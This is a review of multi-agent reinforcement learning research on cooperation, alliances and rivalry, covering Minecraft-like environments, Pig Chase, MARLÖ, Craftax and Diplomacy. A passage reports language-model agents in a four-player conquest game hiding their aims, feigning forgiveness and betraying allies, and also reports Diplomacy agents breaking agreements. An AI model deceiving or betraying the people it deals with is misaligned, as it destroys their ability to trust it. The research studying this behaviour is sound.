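Some evidence from simulation suggests that such links can sustain cooperation. In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) studied pairs of players who move between a rich state and a poor one. Both states are Prisoner's Dilemmas in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 1.8 in the rich state or 1.3 in the poor one. The pair stays in the rich state only if both cooperate, and otherwise spends one round in the poor state.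 The simulated players used strategies that took only the last round into account. They changed strategies mostly by copying more successful members of their population, and they did not use reinforcement learning.

Players who knew which state they were in learned to cooperate consistently, while players who did not know mostly defected. Kleshnina and colleagues then changed one rule, so that a pair could leave the poor state only if at least one of them cooperated there. After this change, players cooperated more when they did not know the state. Across the many games they analysed, knowing the state usually helped cooperation. In Minecraft, a player who can't see what a partner is carrying may likewise not know which phase they are in.

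### Alliances among three or more players

Two players in a zero-sum game have no reason to cooperate, but adding a third can give two of them a reason to, even if all the rewards still add up to zero. If three players draw lots for the diamond, which is worth 4, each can expect 1.33. If two of them keep the third away and toss a coin for it, those two can expect 2 each. Each ally is then tempted to take the diamond from the other.

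*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) defines an alliance dilemma as a social dilemma that remains between two players when every other player's policy is held fixed. The paper calls the dilemma "strict" if mutual cooperation also beats taking turns at exploiting each other, but the basic definition doesn't require this.

One estimate of how common alliance dilemmas are comes from 1,000 randomly generated symmetric games with three players and two actions each. In each game, one "stubborn" player followed a fixed policy, and eleven such policies were tried. Alliance dilemmas occurred in 54% of the games, and 12% of those were strict. These percentages depend on how the games are generated, but they suggest that alliance dilemmas are not rare.

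In the game Matching, a player gets nothing if its action differs from that of the other two, who then get 1/2 each. If all three match, everyone gets 1/3. Suppose the stubborn player always picks the first action. The other two do best if both pick the second, which gives them 1/2 each, but one who tries it alone gets nothing, so they face fear without greed. Learning agents almost always ended up copying the stubborn player, which gave everyone 1/3.

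In Odd One Out, a player whose action differs from the other two wins the whole reward of 1. Against the same stubborn player, each of the others is tempted, this time by greed, to be the odd one out, but if both try, the stubborn player wins. If each matched the stubborn player three-quarters of the time, together they would average 3/8. The learners instead stopped matching altogether, so they got nothing.

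Hughes and colleagues then tried a longer game, Gifting, in which each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On each turn a player must give one of its own chips to someone else or throw it away. The players with the most chips at the end share a reward of 1. Two players who swap chips would beat the third and get 1/2 each, but each would do better by accepting chips and giving none.

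Three independent learners quickly learned to throw away all their chips, and drew with 1/3 each. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that always copied the first learner's moves, the first learner began giving chips to the program, and the two got 1/2 each. So the learner could keep up an exchange even though the three learners never started one among themselves.

Contracts solved this by letting players commit to joint actions. At each step, a player could name a partner, an action for that partner and an action of its own. If two players made identical offers, the game forced both to comply. Two learners that could sign contracts shut out a third that could not. When all three could sign, they competed for partners and their rewards fluctuated during training. A version that fined players for breaking a contract, instead of forcing them to comply, also produced alliances,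 though the players gave fewer chips. This version required making agents sign some contracts at random during training, because early on they acted randomly, broke most of their promises and learned to avoid signing.

Most multiplayer games do not enforce agreements between players. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and usually need each other's help to advance. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles et al., 2022) added a way of negotiating to agents that had already learned the game through reinforcement learning. With binding agreements, negotiating agents won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate. When agents could break agreements, even those that used a simple method of doing so won almost three times as often as agents that always kept them.

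When most of the other agents punished anyone who broke an agreement, simple deviators lost this advantage and won less often than the agents that kept their word. A deviator that optimised its behaviour against the punishers broke agreements very rarely but still had a slight advantage. As with the 2/3 threshold, but at a larger scale, betrayal brought less benefit when the victims responded. However, punishing also hurt the punishers, and their population was not completely stable when its members could keep learning.

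Alliances can also end because they succeed in making a member stronger. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) had language models play Diplomacy and record each other as anything from ally to enemy. A player's standing with the others typically fell as its army grew. This looks like an alignment shift caused by the state of the game, since a neighbour that is useful against a third player while weak may win once it grows strong.

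Language models also seem to benefit from being able to change partners. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a four-player conquest game in which each player has a secret pair of regions to capture. Only one player can win, and nothing enforces the deals players make. Agents won 22.2% of games under normal conditions, 16.7% when told to deal with only one opponent, and 12.3% when they could not negotiate.

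### Did interests change, or only behaviour?

Rivals can trade without any change in their interests. Two players who both want the diamond might exchange wood for food because each has something that the other values more, which means they were never pure rivals. In a two-player zero-sum game no exchange could benefit both, so a willing trade between well-informed players shows that the game is not zero-sum between them. They may still be in a zero-sum game with a third player, as in Gifting, where the trade comes at that player's expense. A trade can also cause an alignment shift later. If one player uses the wood to make a pickaxe, the two may start competing for iron that only one of them could mine before.

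Betrayal planned from the start involves even less change. A player who intends to help for ten nights and then take everything follows one policy throughout. On the last day, its actions change and its partner learns of the plan, but its interests stay the same.

O'Neill and colleagues describe a game much like this. On turn 3, the yellow player hid from blue that their objectives conflicted. It allied with both blue and green, then persuaded blue to attack green. After blue betrayed it, yellow pretended to forgive blue and used blue's support until turn 17, when it turned on blue and won. The researchers tracked deception through the reasons the models wrote out, and by that measure agents deceived someone in 20.2% of negotiations. Those written reasons may not fully explain why a model acts as it does.

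From the partner's side, planned betrayal looks the same as opportunism. An opportunist might accept coin tosses while another night is likely, then grab the diamond once the chance of one falls below 2/3, because the state of the game has changed what the player stands to gain. A researcher could try to tell the two apart by replaying the last day with another night certain to follow. The opportunist should go back to tossing a coin, while a player with a fixed plan would still grab the diamond.

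Fixed specialisms are the reverse case, in which players have very different abilities but the same interests. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) presents Craftax-Coop, a survival game with a Miner, a Forager and a Warrior. Only the Miner can make pickaxes, only the Forager can hunt animals for food and collect water, and only the Warrior can make the better swords. To make a stone sword, the Warrior has to ask the Miner for stone. But all three agents receive every reward, whoever earned it, so the Miner gains as much from the sword as the Warrior does.

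Task role and alignment are therefore separate settings. A related game by Al Omari and colleagues, Craftax-MA, has no specialisms and lets researchers choose between shared and individual rewards in the same world. If researchers rewarded each agent in Craftax-Coop only for its own achievements, the jobs would stay the same, but the Miner would have a reason to withhold stone until the Forager or the Warrior offered something in return.

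A single move can change both an agent's job and how cooperative it is. In Cleanup, an agent that stops cleaning the water to pick apples has switched tasks and started to free-ride, though its incentives may not have changed.

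## Why researchers use Minecraft, and the case against it

Cleanup's designers built it around one dilemma, but in a single Minecraft world, nights are safer with a partner, a group can use up the trees, and only one player can have each piece of ore. This mixture attracts researchers who study how players' interests shift between aligned and opposed, although the game entered AI research for broader reasons. In *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation*, Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues (2016) wanted agents that could learn many tasks, and they mentioned collaboration as one use alongside navigation, survival and problem solving.

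The case for using Minecraft to study mixed motives depends on particular rules of the game, most of which work less well for experimenters than for players.

### Scarcity, leftovers and trade

Under Minecraft's ordinary rules, iron runs out and trees regrow only from saplings, so the mine and the grove need no special programming. But the world is about 60 million blocks across, so two players who have emptied a mine can usually find another. Scarcity then depends on how far the agents can travel, and a researcher who wants a real commons has to fence off part of the map. The size of the fenced area partly determines how much the agents will fight, since agents in Gathering fired more when apples were scarce.

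Whatever players build stays until somebody or something breaks it, and the game keeps no record of who owns it. Anyone can use a crafting table that another player left behind, or empty an ordinary chest. One player's work can therefore help or hurt players they never meet, and it can help without being intended to. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, found that agents in MAC, their simplified imitation of Minecraft, mostly used crafting tables that others had placed. But four agents choosing tables at random would also use someone else's about three-quarters of the time. The reward for placing a table also came only once, so no agent gained by building a second.

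Players can also fight, unless the server's owner has turned fighting off. They can trade too, but the game's trading screen works only with computer-controlled villagers. A player who wants to swap wood for another player's food has to drop the wood on the ground or leave it in a chest, and trust the other player to hand over the food. Whoever goes first may get nothing in return, so each swap is a small dilemma that researchers don't have to design.

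Agents may never get as far as trading, because they first need something to trade. *Craftium* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) tested PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in an open world much like Minecraft. The agent hunted animals and fought some monsters, but completed only the first tool-making stage, collecting wood. Two such agents would probably ignore each other, and a researcher could mistake their lack of skill for a lack of interest in interacting. Other methods have done much better. OpenAI's VPT, which first learned from a large amount of video of people playing, made diamond tools. Still, researchers can learn little from a test of sharing until the agents can reliably produce a surplus.

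Part of the difficulty is operating the controls. Craftium's default controls, which resemble those of Minecraft research platforms, have 21 keys that an agent can press in any combination, giving over two million possibilities at each step, not counting the mouse. In MAC, an agent chooses from 17 actions and can collect wood from a tree with a single action.

### Rewards that somebody has to write

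Minecraft has no fixed conditions for winning or losing. Killing the Ender Dragon, the monster at the end of a long chain of tasks, brings up the closing credits, but play continues afterwards and nobody has lost. If players take sides, they do so because of their own goals. Li and colleagues think the lack of fixed conditions makes Minecraft resemble the real world, although they also mention the game's blocky graphics and simplified physics.

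Whether learning agents are rivals depends on the reward function, and the researcher who writes it can give them a shared interest without meaning to. To study competition in MAC, Ye and colleagues gave an agent +1 for attacking another and −0.5 for being attacked. If two agents hit each other once, each gains 0.5, or about 0.45 after a separate reward for changes in health. Both therefore gain reward by trading blows for as long as they survive, even though the setting is described as competition. The agents did not settle into trading blows, and kept further apart than usual.

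The duel that Malagón and colleagues built to demonstrate Craftium is also not zero-sum, since a player gets +1 for a punch and −0.1 for taking damage. They trained one policy against itself and its return rose. The average return could not rise in a zero-sum game, because the two sides' returns in self-play would average zero however good the policy became.

Supporters of Minecraft can reply that even small Markov games need a reward function. The important choice is which events to reward. Agents in Gathering earned no reward for tagging each other, so when they began to do it, Leibo and colleagues could learn something about scarcity. A researcher using Minecraft can keep that advantage by rewarding iron and survival but not fighting or helping. Training then takes longer, because the agents have to discover for themselves that fighting or helping increases their reward.

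### Long tasks in a slow game

Tasks in Minecraft are long because each tool gives access to the next material. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to collect stone, a stone one to collect iron and an iron one to collect diamonds. The length of these tasks gives partners time to become rivals, and lets earlier conflicts affect how players treat each other later.

The length also makes learning harder. The game runs at 20 ticks per second, according to *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019), so a full 20-minute day lasts 24,000 ticks. An agent that acts on every tick with a discount factor of 0.99 has a horizon of about 100 steps, or five seconds. In the afternoon, it would take the diamond and give almost no weight to the coming night. A discount factor of 0.99996 would extend the horizon to 25,000 steps, slightly more than a day. Researchers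 can also cover more game time by letting the agent choose an action less often, but it then reacts more slowly.

Minecraft is also slow to simulate. Malagón and colleagues timed MineDojo, a research framework built on Minecraft, at about 72 steps per second on a machine with one graphics card. At that speed, a 40-million-step run, the length used in Gathering, would take more than six days.

Malagón and colleagues give several reasons why Minecraft runs slowly. It is a complete commercial game written in Java, and its source code is closed, so researchers can't remove the parts an experiment doesn't need. It is also designed to run with a monitor, so MineDojo has to run extra software that imitates one.

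Researchers have responded partly by using smaller tasks. Mini-games such as Pig Chase and those of the MARLÖ competition put agents in a small area with a set goal, so episodes are short and agents don't have to find food. This works, but it gives up much of what made Minecraft attractive, because the designers are again choosing the dilemma that agents face.

Another response is to rebuild the game. Craftium uses Luanti, an open-source engine for worlds made of blocks, and runs at about 2,747 steps per second, which cuts the six days to about four hours. Researchers define an environment's rewards and rules in short scripts, and several agents can share the world. MAC is flat and much simpler, and by running hundreds of copies at once it completes 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics card. These speeds are not strictly comparable, because Malagón and colleagues timed single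 copies of Craftium that produced images, while most of the MAC experiments used a compact list of numbers instead.

### Connecting agents to the game

Project Malmo, Johnson and colleagues' platform, is a modification that runs inside ordinary Minecraft. A researcher describes an experiment in a "mission" file. According to Microsoft's *XML Schema Documentation*, the file has one section for the shared world and one for each agent. Each agent's section lists what the agent observes, which commands it can give and what earns it reward, such as collecting an item or reaching a place. Agents in the same world can therefore have quite different interests.

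Malmo supports several players by running several copies of the game, all connected to one server. In Microsoft's *MalmoEnv*, a Python interface to Malmo, each agent has its own copy, and the first agent's copy coordinates the start of each episode. Ten agents need ten copies, which makes the speed problem worse. Malmo also uses an old version of Minecraft, listed as 1.11.2 in *Project Malmo (Microsoft Research)*, part of the documentation for MOSAIC, a tool that connects to Malmo.

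Malmo's settings help with the complaint that nobody can tell what causes a behaviour in such a busy world. To study the shelter alone, a researcher can start the mission at midnight, stop the clock, allow only zombies to appear and give both agents the same supplies. Restoring one element at a time then shows which ones change the agents' behaviour. Some settings change more than one thing, however. Creative mode, for example, removes hunger but also scarcity, because players have an infinite supply of blocks. To study the grove without hunger, it would be better to stay in survival mode and give the agents food at the start.

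*MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019) is best known for its recordings of human play, which contain over 60 million pairs of a game state and the action a person took in it. At 20 pairs per second, that is more than 800 hours. An agent can learn the basics by imitating these recordings before it starts learning from reward, so it needs less time to learn to gather wood and stone. MineRL's *Agent Handlers* also let a researcher set an agent's starting health, its possessions and how fast it breaks blocks.

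The MineRL simulator is a modified copy of Malmo that runs in step with the agent. Li and colleagues list multi-agent interaction among its features, but Malagón and colleagues mark it as having no multi-agent support. MineRL's documentation partly explains the disagreement. The software treats a single-agent environment as a special case of a multi-agent one, so the underlying code can handle several agents, but the standard tasks, such as obtaining a diamond, are for one.

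Mineflayer is a JavaScript library that lets a program log in to a Minecraft server as a player, without displaying any graphics. Through the library, the program can read what blocks and players are nearby and call functions for digging, crafting, attacking and chatting. An add-on finds paths. Several programs and people can play on the same server. Mineflayer has no reward function, and researchers use it mainly for language-model agents that are already trained. *PillagerBench* (2025), a benchmark for competing teams of such agents, points out that agents that work in text need some way to translate between the 3D world and words.

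A ready-made control library such as Mineflayer is probably the best way to give agents basic skills, since an agent that can call a function to fetch wood can focus on whether to share it. But the library introduces distortions. A server normally sends players data about blocks hidden inside rock, so a Mineflayer agent may know where the iron is without looking, unless the researcher hides that data. The available functions also affect behaviour. If attacking takes one call and handing over food takes five, agents may look more hostile than they are.

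A slow agent can also look like an uncooperative one. An ordinary server keeps running while an agent decides, and Malagón and colleagues warn that monsters can attack a player whose agent has not yet replied. A language model that takes ten seconds to answer misses 200 ticks. If it reaches the shelter door too late, its partner loses the food, just as if the agent had chosen to hide. Craftium can make the server wait, and Malmo has an option for taking turns, but both remove some of the real game's time pressure.

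### The case for small grid worlds

Researchers who prefer small grid worlds usually want to know why agents cooperate or fight, and for this they need many repeated runs that differ in one respect. Testing five rates of apple growth and five lengths of time-out, with five runs of 40 million steps for each combination, would take 5 billion steps. One copy of MineDojo would need more than two years to run them, while a world as fast as MAC would need about two days. Running many copies of MineDojo in parallel would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the computing cost.

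Small worlds also let researchers remove a part and see what happens, as Perolat and colleagues did when they disabled the beam in their commons game. Causes are harder to establish even in MAC, which is far simpler than Minecraft. Agents there achieved less than the baseline when Ye and colleagues rewarded attacks, and also when all agents shared one reward. The researchers suggest that the shared reward gave a noisier signal about each agent's own actions, and that competition drove agents apart, but these are hypotheses. In their own work, they mostly chose the compact observations over images because these need a smaller network and less training, and make it quicker to try new ideas.

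Malagón and colleagues acknowledge that computing costs often confine multi-agent research to simple environments, but they consider this a limitation. Flat worlds leave out three-dimensional navigation and spatial reasoning. A more specific worry for research on mixed motives is that the designer of a grid world usually decides in advance which actions help and which harm, so the agents have little chance to find a form of partnership the designer hadn't thought of. This worry is valid but easy to overstate, since the agents in Perolat and colleagues' study learned to preserve a commons by tagging without being told that this could work.

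The case for grid worlds seems stronger when the aim is to identify causes. Rich worlds are more useful for testing whether agents can recognise a partner or a rival when the situation has no obvious label, which is difficult in a game with only two things to do. Fast imitations of Minecraft have weakened the speed argument for grid worlds, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much an experimenter can leave uncontrolled.

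### Worlds that keep running

Some online games keep one world going for years, with far more players than a typical Minecraft server. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, built such a world for research, with large populations, long time horizons and open-ended tasks. Agents that trained in large populations explored more. A later competition drew over 1,600 submitted policies. Its organisers concluded in *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) that the main short-term obstacle to reinforcement learning in complex multi-agent worlds was a lack of tools and infrastructure, more than a lack of algorithms. Much of the effort with Minecraft has likewise gone into making the game usable at all.

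Google DeepMind has chosen a commercial game instead. EVE Online is a space simulation that opened in 2003, in which thousands of players share one universe. They run its economy and form their own alliances, some of which go to war. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, describe a research partnership with its developer, Fenris Creations. They want to study whether agents can:

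- keep learning new skills without losing old ones;
- remember events over very long periods;
- plan over weeks, months or even years;
- deal with cooperation, competition, negotiation and economics among many players.

An alliance in EVE can last longer than any Minecraft experiment, so a betrayal might come after months of real help. But the objections to Minecraft apply even more strongly to EVE. A plan that takes a year at normal speed gives a researcher one result a year, and nobody can rerun a live universe with one rule changed.

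The research begins in an offline copy of EVE Online, which keeps half-trained agents away from live players and should let researchers restart and vary the world. But the copy lacks the people whose alliances and wars make EVE interesting, so its politics will depend on which agents or scripted characters the researchers add. The next stage brings in people through EVE Frontier, a related game with programmable structures, where the partners want to study how humans and agents can share a world. Google DeepMind would consider bringing agents into the live EVE Online only once their capabilities are mature.

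## Reinforcement-learning experiments in Minecraft and its fast imitations

The multi-agent experiments researchers have finished in Minecraft are tiny compared with EVE Online. One of the best documented puts two players and a pig in a pen five blocks wide.

### Pig Chase

Microsoft built this game for a 2017 contest, the Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge. Kuno and Schwiderski-Grosche (2017), in *Presenting the winners of the Project Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge*, report that more than 80 student teams from 26 countries entered. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *HogRider*, describe the agent with the highest scores and set out the rules:

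- The players take turns. On each turn a player moves forward, turns left or turns right, at a cost of 1 point.
- If blocks and players surround the pig completely, both players get 25 points.
- The first player to reach one of the two exits gets 5 points, and the other gets nothing.
- The episode ends when either of these happens, after 25 steps, or after about 100 seconds.

Microsoft Research's *Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge* describes a pig-catching game that the organisers modelled on the Stag Hunt. It usually takes two players to corner the pig, but one can do it alone if the pig has wandered into an exit.

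Leaving is the safe choice. If moves carried no penalty, hunting would be better whenever the chance of catching the pig was above 1/5. With the penalty of one point per move, a player three moves from an exit gets 5 − 3 = 2 points by leaving, provided the other player doesn't get there first. A hunt that takes eight moves and succeeds with probability p is worth 25p − 8 points on average, so hunting is better only if p is above 0.4.

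The value of p depends mainly on the other player, which was always one of two programs that Microsoft supplied. In three-quarters of episodes it was Focused, which took the shortest path to the pig. In the rest it was Random, which chose among the three moves with equal probability. The program stayed the same throughout an episode, but the contestant's agent had to work out which one it was playing with.

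#### How HogRider recognised its partner

HogRider began each episode by assuming a probability of 0.25 that its partner was Random, and updated the probability after every move the partner made. The standard way to do this is Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of whichever type was more likely to make the move. Xiong and colleagues had almost finished the agent when they discovered that the game reported the partner's move wrongly about a quarter of the time.

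Errors like this can ruin the standard rule. Suppose a Focused partner would certainly go forward, and the game reports a left turn. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of Random to 1, and no later move can lower it again. Xiong and colleagues therefore built the error into the rule:

P(type | move) = P(type) × [(1 − u) × P(move | type) + u × P(move | error)] / P(move)

Here u is the error rate, 0.25, and P(move | error) is the probability of that move in a faulty report. If all three moves are equally likely in a faulty report, the left turn raises the probability of Random from 0.25 to 0.57.

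They also dampened the update by squeezing the factor that multiplies the old probability into the range between 0.5 and 2. In the example, the factor shrinks from 2.29 to 1.86, and the probability of Random rises only to 0.46. If the partner then goes forward as expected, that probability drops back to 0.28.

| Update rule | Focused partners recognised | Random partners recognised | Points per step |
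|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 57.8% | 95.5% | 2.456 |
| Corrected for errors | 70.1% | 88.6% | 2.505 |
| Corrected and dampened | 96.1% | 86.3% | 2.752 |

With the standard rule, HogRider misclassified over 40% of its reliable (Focused) partners as Random. The dampened rule made it slightly worse at identifying Random partners, but Focused partners were three times as common as Random ones.

HogRider learned a separate policy for each type of partner by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for every action in every state and corrects the estimates after each episode. Minecraft's slowness made this difficult. At five seconds per episode, 100,000 episodes take about six days. Xiong and colleagues replaced exact positions with distances, which cut the number of states from about 4 million to 60,000. They also filled in the table in advance from a hand-made decision tree.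 The agent then trained for only about 3,000 episodes against each type.

The hand-made starting values raised the score against Focused partners by 10.9%. During training, HogRider tried only actions whose value in the table was at least half that of the best action, because fully random exploration made it play worse for a while. A good part of its skill therefore came from its designers' reasoning about the game. This was sensible with so little training time, but it makes the result weaker evidence of what agents would discover on their own.

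#### How good was it?

HogRider averaged 2.752 points per step. The next four teams were The Danish Puppeteers with 2.435, Bacon Gulch with 1.681, Village People with 1.618 and AASMA with 0.591. Ten PhD candidates who played the same game averaged 2.149.

Xiong and colleagues call HogRider's lead significant, but Kuno and Schwiderski-Grosche, who reported the results for Microsoft, wrote that many different approaches had achieved very similar game scores and that none was clearly superior. The two accounts may differ because they use different measures. Points per step exaggerate differences in speed. If every episode ended with a caught pig, HogRider's 2.752 points per step would mean a catch after about 6.7 steps and 18.3 points per game, while Bacon Gulch's 1.681 would mean about 9.3 steps and 15.7 points. HogRider leads by 64% in points per step but would lead by only about 17% in points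 per game.

The judges also considered novelty and awarded two sets of prizes. HogRider came first in the set that offered a research grant, and Bacon Gulch came first in the set that offered places at a summer school.

#### Partners who never became rivals

The reward function in Pig Chase never changes, but the alignment between the players' interests can still shift. While there is time to corner the pig, each player gains from the other's help. If the pig is out of reach and only four moves are left, the players can only race each other for the 5 points at the exit.

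The contest hardly tested this, because neither of Microsoft's programs headed for an exit on purpose. HogRider had to find out whether its partner was competent, but it could assume that the partner was not trying to reach an exit first. It also relied on the partner's type staying fixed. One move can at most double a probability under the dampened rule, so if HogRider had put the probability of Random at only 2%, it would need at least five moves to detect that a Focused partner had turned random, which is a long time in a game of 25 steps.

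Researchers still use Pig Chase with people. Dulam and Dancy (2025), in *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI*, analysed 935 participants who played a browser version with a partner that always chased the pig. To study how beliefs about an AI's training data affect cooperation, they told different groups different things about whose behaviour the partner had learned from. Participants scored in 67% of trials and took the exit in 12%. Many of those exits were probably not free choices, because the researchers had told everyone to leave on one of the twelve trials as an attention check, and that trial alone makes up about 8% of the total.

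### MARLÖ

Pig Chase had one small map and two possible partners. The Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in MalmÖ competition, or MARLÖ, followed in 2018 and asked for agents that could cope with several games, changing maps and one another. Perez-Liebana, Kramer and colleagues (2019), in *The Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in MalmÖ (MARLÖ) Competition*, describe three games:

- In Mob Chase, two or more agents try to corner an animal. Catching it is worth 1 point to the players, and leaving through an exit is worth 0.2.
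- In Build Battle, two teams each try to build a given structure before time runs out. Agents get 0.2 for placing a block correctly or removing a wrong one, and lose 0.2 for the reverse.
- In Treasure Hunt, each team has collectors, who can pick up treasure, and fighters, who deal with monsters. Everyone on a team gets 0.25 when its collector takes the treasure and 0.5 when the collector reaches the exit, while the other team loses the same amounts. If anybody on a team dies, the whole team loses 1.

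Mob Chase is the game most similar to Pig Chase. Hofmann (2018), in *MARLO AI summer school*, gave a simplified payoff table for it. If both players hunt, each gets 5. A player who hunts alone gets nothing, and a player who leaves gets 1 whatever the other does. This is again a Stag Hunt, and hunting is the better choice if the other player hunts more than a fifth of the time. Hofmann deliberately chose general-sum games, calling them the most realistic kind but also hard.

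The teams are fixed in the other two games. Collector and fighter are task roles, and a collector never gains from a teammate's death. In Build Battle, a team earns nothing under these rules when the other team builds badly, so the teams compete mainly for their place in the ranking. The rewards do prevent an agent from earning points by repeatedly placing and removing the same block, since the gains and losses cancel.

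The tournament format could have changed how the players' interests aligned. Perez-Liebana and colleagues planned a series of leagues in which every team met every other, with teams ranked by their total score over all three games. If two teams in such a league caught the animal together in Mob Chase, both would gain a point on everyone else. In a final between two teams, however, a joint catch would leave them level, while if one team left by itself, it would be 0.2 ahead. An agent trained only on the game's rewards would still hunt, though a designer who wanted to win the final might prefer it to leave.

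#### What the entrants achieved

The contest had 133 participants, according to Microsoft Research's *Winners announced in multi-agent reinforcement learning challenge*. Many used standard deep reinforcement learning, especially PPO and deep Q-networks (Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table). A team from Bielefeld University won first place with an agent that imitated people's actions, using recordings of them catching, attacking and defending in different environments.

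The organisers kept the final tasks secret until the deadline so that agents could not rely on memorised maps. Andrew Melnik, who supervised the winning team, found the changes in appearance hardest, as target objects, block textures, weather and light all varied between tasks. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in visual perception, and comparatively little in judging what the other players wanted. Microsoft Research published the ranking without game scores, so it is hard to tell how often the agents caught anything together. Katja Hofmann, who led Project Malmo, said at the time that generalising across tasks and agents was "nowhere near solved".

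In both contests, agents could practise in Minecraft for only thousands of episodes when they needed millions. The best entries made up the difference with human knowledge, in the form of a decision tree in one contest and recordings of human play in the other.

### Two projects called Multi-Agent Craftax

Fast imitations of Minecraft largely removed that limit. Craftax is a single-player survival game for AI research, in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters on a grid. In 2025 two groups published multiplayer versions, both called Multi-Agent Craftax.

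| | Ye and colleagues | Al Omari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | MAC | Craftax-MA and Craftax-Coop |
| Original game | Craftax-Classic, with 22 achievements | The full Craftax, with nine levels |
| Agents | Four | Up to four in Craftax-MA, three in Craftax-Coop |
| Training | 100 million steps | 1 billion steps, with one run of 5 billion |
| Rewards | Individual, except in one test of sharing | Either kind in Craftax-MA, shared in Craftax-Coop |
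| Main interest | Whether agents learn from or help one another | Whether current methods can cope with long, difficult tasks |

In both projects, an agent earns a reward only the first time it completes an achievement in an episode, such as collecting stone or making a pickaxe. This can reduce rivalry over resources compared with Gathering, where every apple an agent collects is worth 1. An agent in Craftax that has collected its first iron gains no direct reward from a second piece, although it may need more iron for tools.

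#### Borrowed tables

Ye and colleagues trained each agent in MAC by independent learning and recorded which agent placed each crafting table. Agents used their own table less than 10% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance, so some factor other than chance led them to use tables that others had built.

Ye and colleagues suggest that agents may favour other agents' tools, perhaps unintentionally. But placing a table uses up wood, so the builder may have to go and find more before it can make anything. It may then use another agent's table simply because that one is closer.

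The tables seem to have helped. In five training runs with episodes of equal length, agents in a group scored about the same overall as an agent alone but were more likely to reach difficult achievements such as placing a furnace or collecting coal. An agent that finds a table can go straight on to making tools. No agent had to give anything up for this, so the result shows that agents can benefit from each other's presence, but not that they would cooperate if they had to give something up.

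#### Nothing learned from experts?

A second experiment in MAC tested whether a new agent learns from watching a good one. Ye and colleagues first trained expert agents, then put them in a world with a learner and trained only the learner. They compared learners that could see the expert throughout each episode, only for the first 50 steps, or never. The expert was present and placing tables even when the learner couldn't see it, so the same tools were available in all three conditions.

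The result is a cultural transmission score:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's average number of achievements per episode, and A_full, A_half and A_solo are the learner's averages when it sees the expert always, briefly and never, respectively. Ye and colleagues measured E = 15.84, A_full = 14.44, A_half = 14.68 and A_solo = 15.44, which gives a score of −0.056 ± 0.083. When they added a training task in which the learner had to predict what it would see of the other players, the score was −0.010. Neither score is distinguishable from zero.

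They conclude that agents get no benefit from social learning in MAC with present methods. The results support a weaker conclusion, because a learner that never saw the expert already reached 15.44 achievements and had almost nothing left to learn from it. Even if watching had raised the learner to the expert's 15.84, CT would have been about 0.025, too small to distinguish from zero with an error of 0.08. A better test would stop training early, when the learner still plays badly, and measure whether watching an expert makes it improve faster.

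Another explanation, from Ye and colleagues, is that agents rarely stayed close enough to watch each other. When the researchers rewarded agents for keeping others in view, the agents learned to follow one another but completed fewer achievements, probably because staying close left them fewer chances to explore and find their own resources.

#### Paying agents to attack

The experiment with a reward for attacks is a poor test of Ye and colleagues' claim that more competition led to worse performance in their environment. Achievements dropped under this reward, but attacking was impossible under the ordinary rules, so the researchers changed two things at once when they allowed attacks and rewarded them. The reward was also large, since a single hit earned as much as making an iron pickaxe, and an agent could earn it repeatedly but was rewarded for the pickaxe only once. Agents that spend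 their time hitting or avoiding each other will complete fewer achievements, as they would if the researchers had rewarded any other activity that took time away from achievements.

Attacks also shorten lives, since each one takes a point of health from the victim and gives only half a point to the attacker. Ye and colleagues did not hold episode length constant in this comparison, so some agents may have achieved less only because they died sooner.

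Rewarding attacks is also different from letting conflict arise over resources, as it did in Gathering. The simplest explanation for attacks in MAC is the +1 that agents get for each hit. To study scarcity in MAC, researchers could let agents attack without gaining reward or health, and then vary the number of trees and the amount of iron. They would probably also have to reward agents for every piece of iron, because agents that need only a few pieces have little reason to fight over them.

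The reward for attacks made agents stay farther apart than usual, while the shared reward, which also lowered achievements, made them stay closer together. So the rewards did change how agents behaved towards each other.

Only one of the three versions, the one with ordinary individual rewards, leaves much room for the agents' alignment to shift without the researcher arranging it. Early in an episode, a second agent can help by building a table or drawing off a zombie. Later, both agents may need the same diamond, though they can do little except try to reach it first. Ye and colleagues report distances and achievements for whole runs, which would not reveal such a shift.

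#### More agents, fewer resources each

Al Omari and colleagues set a harder task. The full Craftax has nine levels of increasingly dangerous enemies, and the best single agent at the time averaged only about 18% of the maximum reward. In Craftax-MA, they used MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic sees every agent's observations during training. Returns stayed below 15% of the maximum, or fewer than 34 of 226 points per agent, regardless of how many agents played.

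Returns fell as the number of agents rose, more steeply when all agents shared one reward than when each had its own. With individual rewards, agents in larger groups also collected less food, water and stone. Al Omari and colleagues attribute this to competition for resources.

Scarcity is a plausible explanation for food and stone, but it fits water less well, because in the single-player game a lake doesn't run out when someone drinks from it. With larger groups, the researchers also added more monsters to keep the difficulty the same for each agent, and the critic had more observations to take in. Each result rests on only three training runs. Keeping the number of agents at four and halving the supply of stone would show more directly how much of the fall comes from scarcity.

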